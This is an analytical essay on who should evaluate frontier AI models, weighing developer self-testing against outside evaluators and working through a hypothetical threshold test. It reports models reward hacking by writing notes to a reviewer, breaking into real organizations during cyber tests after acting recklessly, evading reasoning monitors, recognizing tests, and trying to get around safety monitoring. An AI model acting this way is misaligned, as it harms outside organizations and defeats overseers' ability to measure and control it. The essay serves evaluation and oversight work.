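Developers will probably keep running most of the tests of their own models, whoever chooses the outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports to the organizations behind them, and 68% were internal. A developer's results deserve suspicion for the reasons given so far, but its staff can find out things that outsiders can't.

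### The case for self-evaluation

Developers can test a model while training it. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task as intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks involved and resumed training from an earlier version. An outside team testing the finished model might have noticed the notes too, but by then the behavior would probably have been much harder to remove.

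Developers' staff also tend to know how to get the most out of their models, as OpenAI's engineers did when they traced a low score on puzzles to a harness that deleted the model's reasoning. They can also search far more material than a visiting team. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet, and found six runs that had ended in break-ins at real organizations. An outsider who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's staff began the search on July 23, stopped all hacking tests the same day and had identified the incidents by the next, whereas outsiders would first have had to negotiate access.

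Security is a weaker argument for self-evaluation than it looks. Every outside team with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target, and METR's two near misses in 2026 show that the danger is real. But some tests of whether a model could help with biological or nuclear weapons draw on classified government information that developers mostly don't have. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues count this as a reason for public bodies to build those tests themselves. Anthropic's own precautions also had a gap. The break-ins happened in test environments built by an outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open without either company noticing. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security but admits that it overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

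The developer's biggest advantage is that it can fix what it finds. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. In April it had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and withdrew them until they were repaired. An outsider could only have recommended these steps. But a company may not use this power. Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

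### How Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins

Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins also shows that developers sometimes publish findings damaging to themselves. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything, so the company could perhaps have kept the incidents quiet for some time.

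Anthropic may have had selfish reasons to disclose the break-ins. OpenAI's disclosure had probably made a confession less embarrassing, and being caught hiding a similar incident would have looked worse. A break-in also advertises a model's abilities, but marketing is not a very convincing motive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking summary of the announcement, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3," but Anthropic stressed that its models had used only basic techniques.

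Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to its models than the evidence justified. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had restarted the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs.

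Anthropic also acknowledged in its September account that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added that one set of new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences.

METR's involvement helped uncover a fourth incident before METR had investigated anything. In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they came across a set that their July search had missed. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, with permission to talk to employees about confidential matters. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken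 unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will publish some damaging findings. It can't show how often developers hide incidents, because outsiders can't count the hidden ones. The episode also suggests that a developer's admission of an incident deserves more trust than its first explanation of the cause. The three incidents reported in July were real, but the list was incomplete and the reassuring interpretation lasted six weeks.

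### The case for outside tests

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that even excellent company teams can't cover everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. About a billion people were using such systems, in many languages, and a company's testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of each. A doctor, a lawyer or a journalist may notice a flaw that the staff would not have thought of. Some flaws affect several companies' models, and an outsider can try the same attack on all of them.

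Outsiders can also find flaws faster than developers once a model is on sale, because so many people are using it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists speed among the benefits of independent evaluation, along with wider participation and coverage. Much of that benefit is lost when people don't know where to report a flaw. According to Longpre, they tend to keep it to themselves, email a single company or post it on social media.

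An outside evaluator loses no sales if a launch slips, so it can more easily tell the public that a developer's argument isn't good enough. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. METR could judge the argument without running a decisive test of its own, and Anthropic's staff would have found it awkward to publish the same verdict on their colleagues' work.

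But an outside review can inherit the gaps in a developer's knowledge. In March, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Nobody yet knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. That incident happened during a test and wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion. Still, a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's account of the model's record would have had incomplete information.

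Neither developers nor outsiders have solved the problem of models that recognize tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that detects it is being observed would behave in real use. Anthropic likewise says that building tests representative of a model's behavior in use is an open research problem.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

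Finding a danger does little good if nobody responds. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence of responses to such findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

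They classified 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had also set criteria in advance for significant risk, and 179 findings met them.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate company response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

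A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts the same as one that did nothing. A new model may also fix dozens of problems at once without an announcement linking each fix to a report. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. If companies fixed half of the 154 problems without leaving the required record, the share they failed to fix would be 43%, and the data can't rule out a much lower figure.

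Selection also affects which cases become public. If an invited evaluator finds a problem before release and the developer fixes it, the finding may never appear in a public report, which makes developers look less responsive than they are. Developers look better than they are when cases are missing because a developer blocked publication of a finding and then did nothing about it.

The missing record would be a problem even if every company had behaved perfectly, because customers and regulators can't check a fix they don't know about. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Even a rule that only required developers to reply in writing to each adverse finding by a set date would show which of the 154 cases with no recorded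 response were refusals to act.

### The interests of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have no model to launch, but their friends, beliefs, funders and reputations can still give them an interest in the result. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the concern about this investigation, but METR would still need a rule on whether the investigator may work on cases involving OpenAI in future.

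People also move between the companies and their evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI. A shared background doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. Barnes told TIME about being one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes gives a practical reason for the overlap. Developers' safety arguments depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who could otherwise work for the developers and competes with them for staff.

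The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Critics have objected to some evaluators' ties to the movement, though Curi gives no example of those ties distorting a finding. Evaluators with this outlook might exaggerate danger, while those with friends at a company might play it down. The two biases need not cancel out, because someone who fears AI in general can still trust one company's staff too much.

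An evaluator's funders can influence which dangers it looks for. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that model reports cite few outside evaluators, that the same ones recur across developers, and that developers fund some of them. The rest of the money comes from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. These findings cover only the funding that organizations disclose. A donor worried about models escaping human control will naturally fund tests for that, while perhaps nobody will fund tests of whether a model gives worse medical advice in Bengali. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that poorly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

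In response to such concerns, METR has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers judge the tests METR has run, but it doesn't lead to tests that nobody has funded. Those would require the wider range of funding sources discussed in the previous section.

An evaluator may also gain from alarming results, because they attract press coverage and can help with fundraising. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects findings. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports show little sign of this bias, since METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low and criticized the evidence on automated research without calling that risk high. But a critic who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic could cite the agreement as proof of leniency. A few reviews can't show whether an evaluator is biased in either direction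 when nobody knows the true level of risk.

A fairer check of evaluators would use models whose faults are already known. Anthropic has deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training tasks, and in simulations the resulting model attacked other organizations' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. A regulator could give evaluators such a model and an ordinary one without telling them which was which. An alarmist evaluator would report serious danger in both, and a lenient or careless one would clear both.

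### Dividing the work on one claim

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, builds a successor, Heron 2. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds at 20 or more of 100 simulated network break-ins, and it claims that the model succeeds at fewer.

#### What the developer tests

Before the final test, the developer publicly records the threshold, the version of the model and the conditions, and discloses every earlier run of the same test. The developer tests a version that does not refuse requests, gives it tools and several attempts, and raises the budget until the score stops improving. Heron 2 succeeds at 17 of 100 break-ins. That is below the threshold, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 26%.

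#### What an outsider repeats

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, suggests that outsiders repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Heron 2's score fits that description, so an outside team runs the developer's test, with the same prompts and scoring, on 900 more break-ins of the same kind. If the combined rate is still 17%, the plausible range narrows to between 15% and 19%. The team has then confirmed that the developer measured correctly under its own conditions, and may also have caught scoring errors.

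The Frontier Model Forum adds that lighter checks may be enough for models far from a threshold. That is sensible only if someone outside the developer has checked the elicitation first. The original Heron's result of 12 seemed comfortably far from the threshold, and a light check of it would have missed the 35.

#### What an outsider chooses freely

A separate team, free to use different methods from the developer's, then looks for a stronger attack. Hacking tests can involve sensitive information, and both the developer and private evaluators have commercial or other interests in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues would give publicly accountable bodies a bigger role in such cases, so a government institute is a natural choice here.

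The institute tries ten harnesses on 100 break-ins each, and the best one succeeds 27 times. It shouldn't publish that figure alone, just as a developer shouldn't publish only the best of 27 leaderboard scores, because the top result may be partly luck. If all ten harnesses had a true success rate of 17% and luck affected each one separately, the best would still succeed about 23 times on average. The institute therefore runs the winning harness on 400 new break-ins, and it succeeds at 100. That is a rate of 25%, with a plausible range of 21% to 29%, so Heron 2 has crossed the threshold.

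#### What they publish

| Step | Who publishes it | Public result | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | Developer | 17 of 100, with the conditions and the number of earlier runs | Test questions and the model's full answers |
| Repeat | Outside team | 17% over all 1,000 break-ins, with any scoring errors | The same material |
| Free test | Government institute | 25% on new break-ins, after trying ten harnesses | Details of the winning harness |
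| Response | Developer | The safeguards it will add, by what date and in response to which finding | Details that would help someone bypass them |

Each outside team also states what access it asked for and didn't get. A regulator receives the private material, so it can check that the published figures match it.

The developer could object, perhaps rightly, that few criminals would build a harness as good as the institute's, and it could publish evidence for this. But it had already recorded a promise to add safeguards at 20%, so it adds them. The institute then retests the protected version with its winning harness and publishes the new score.
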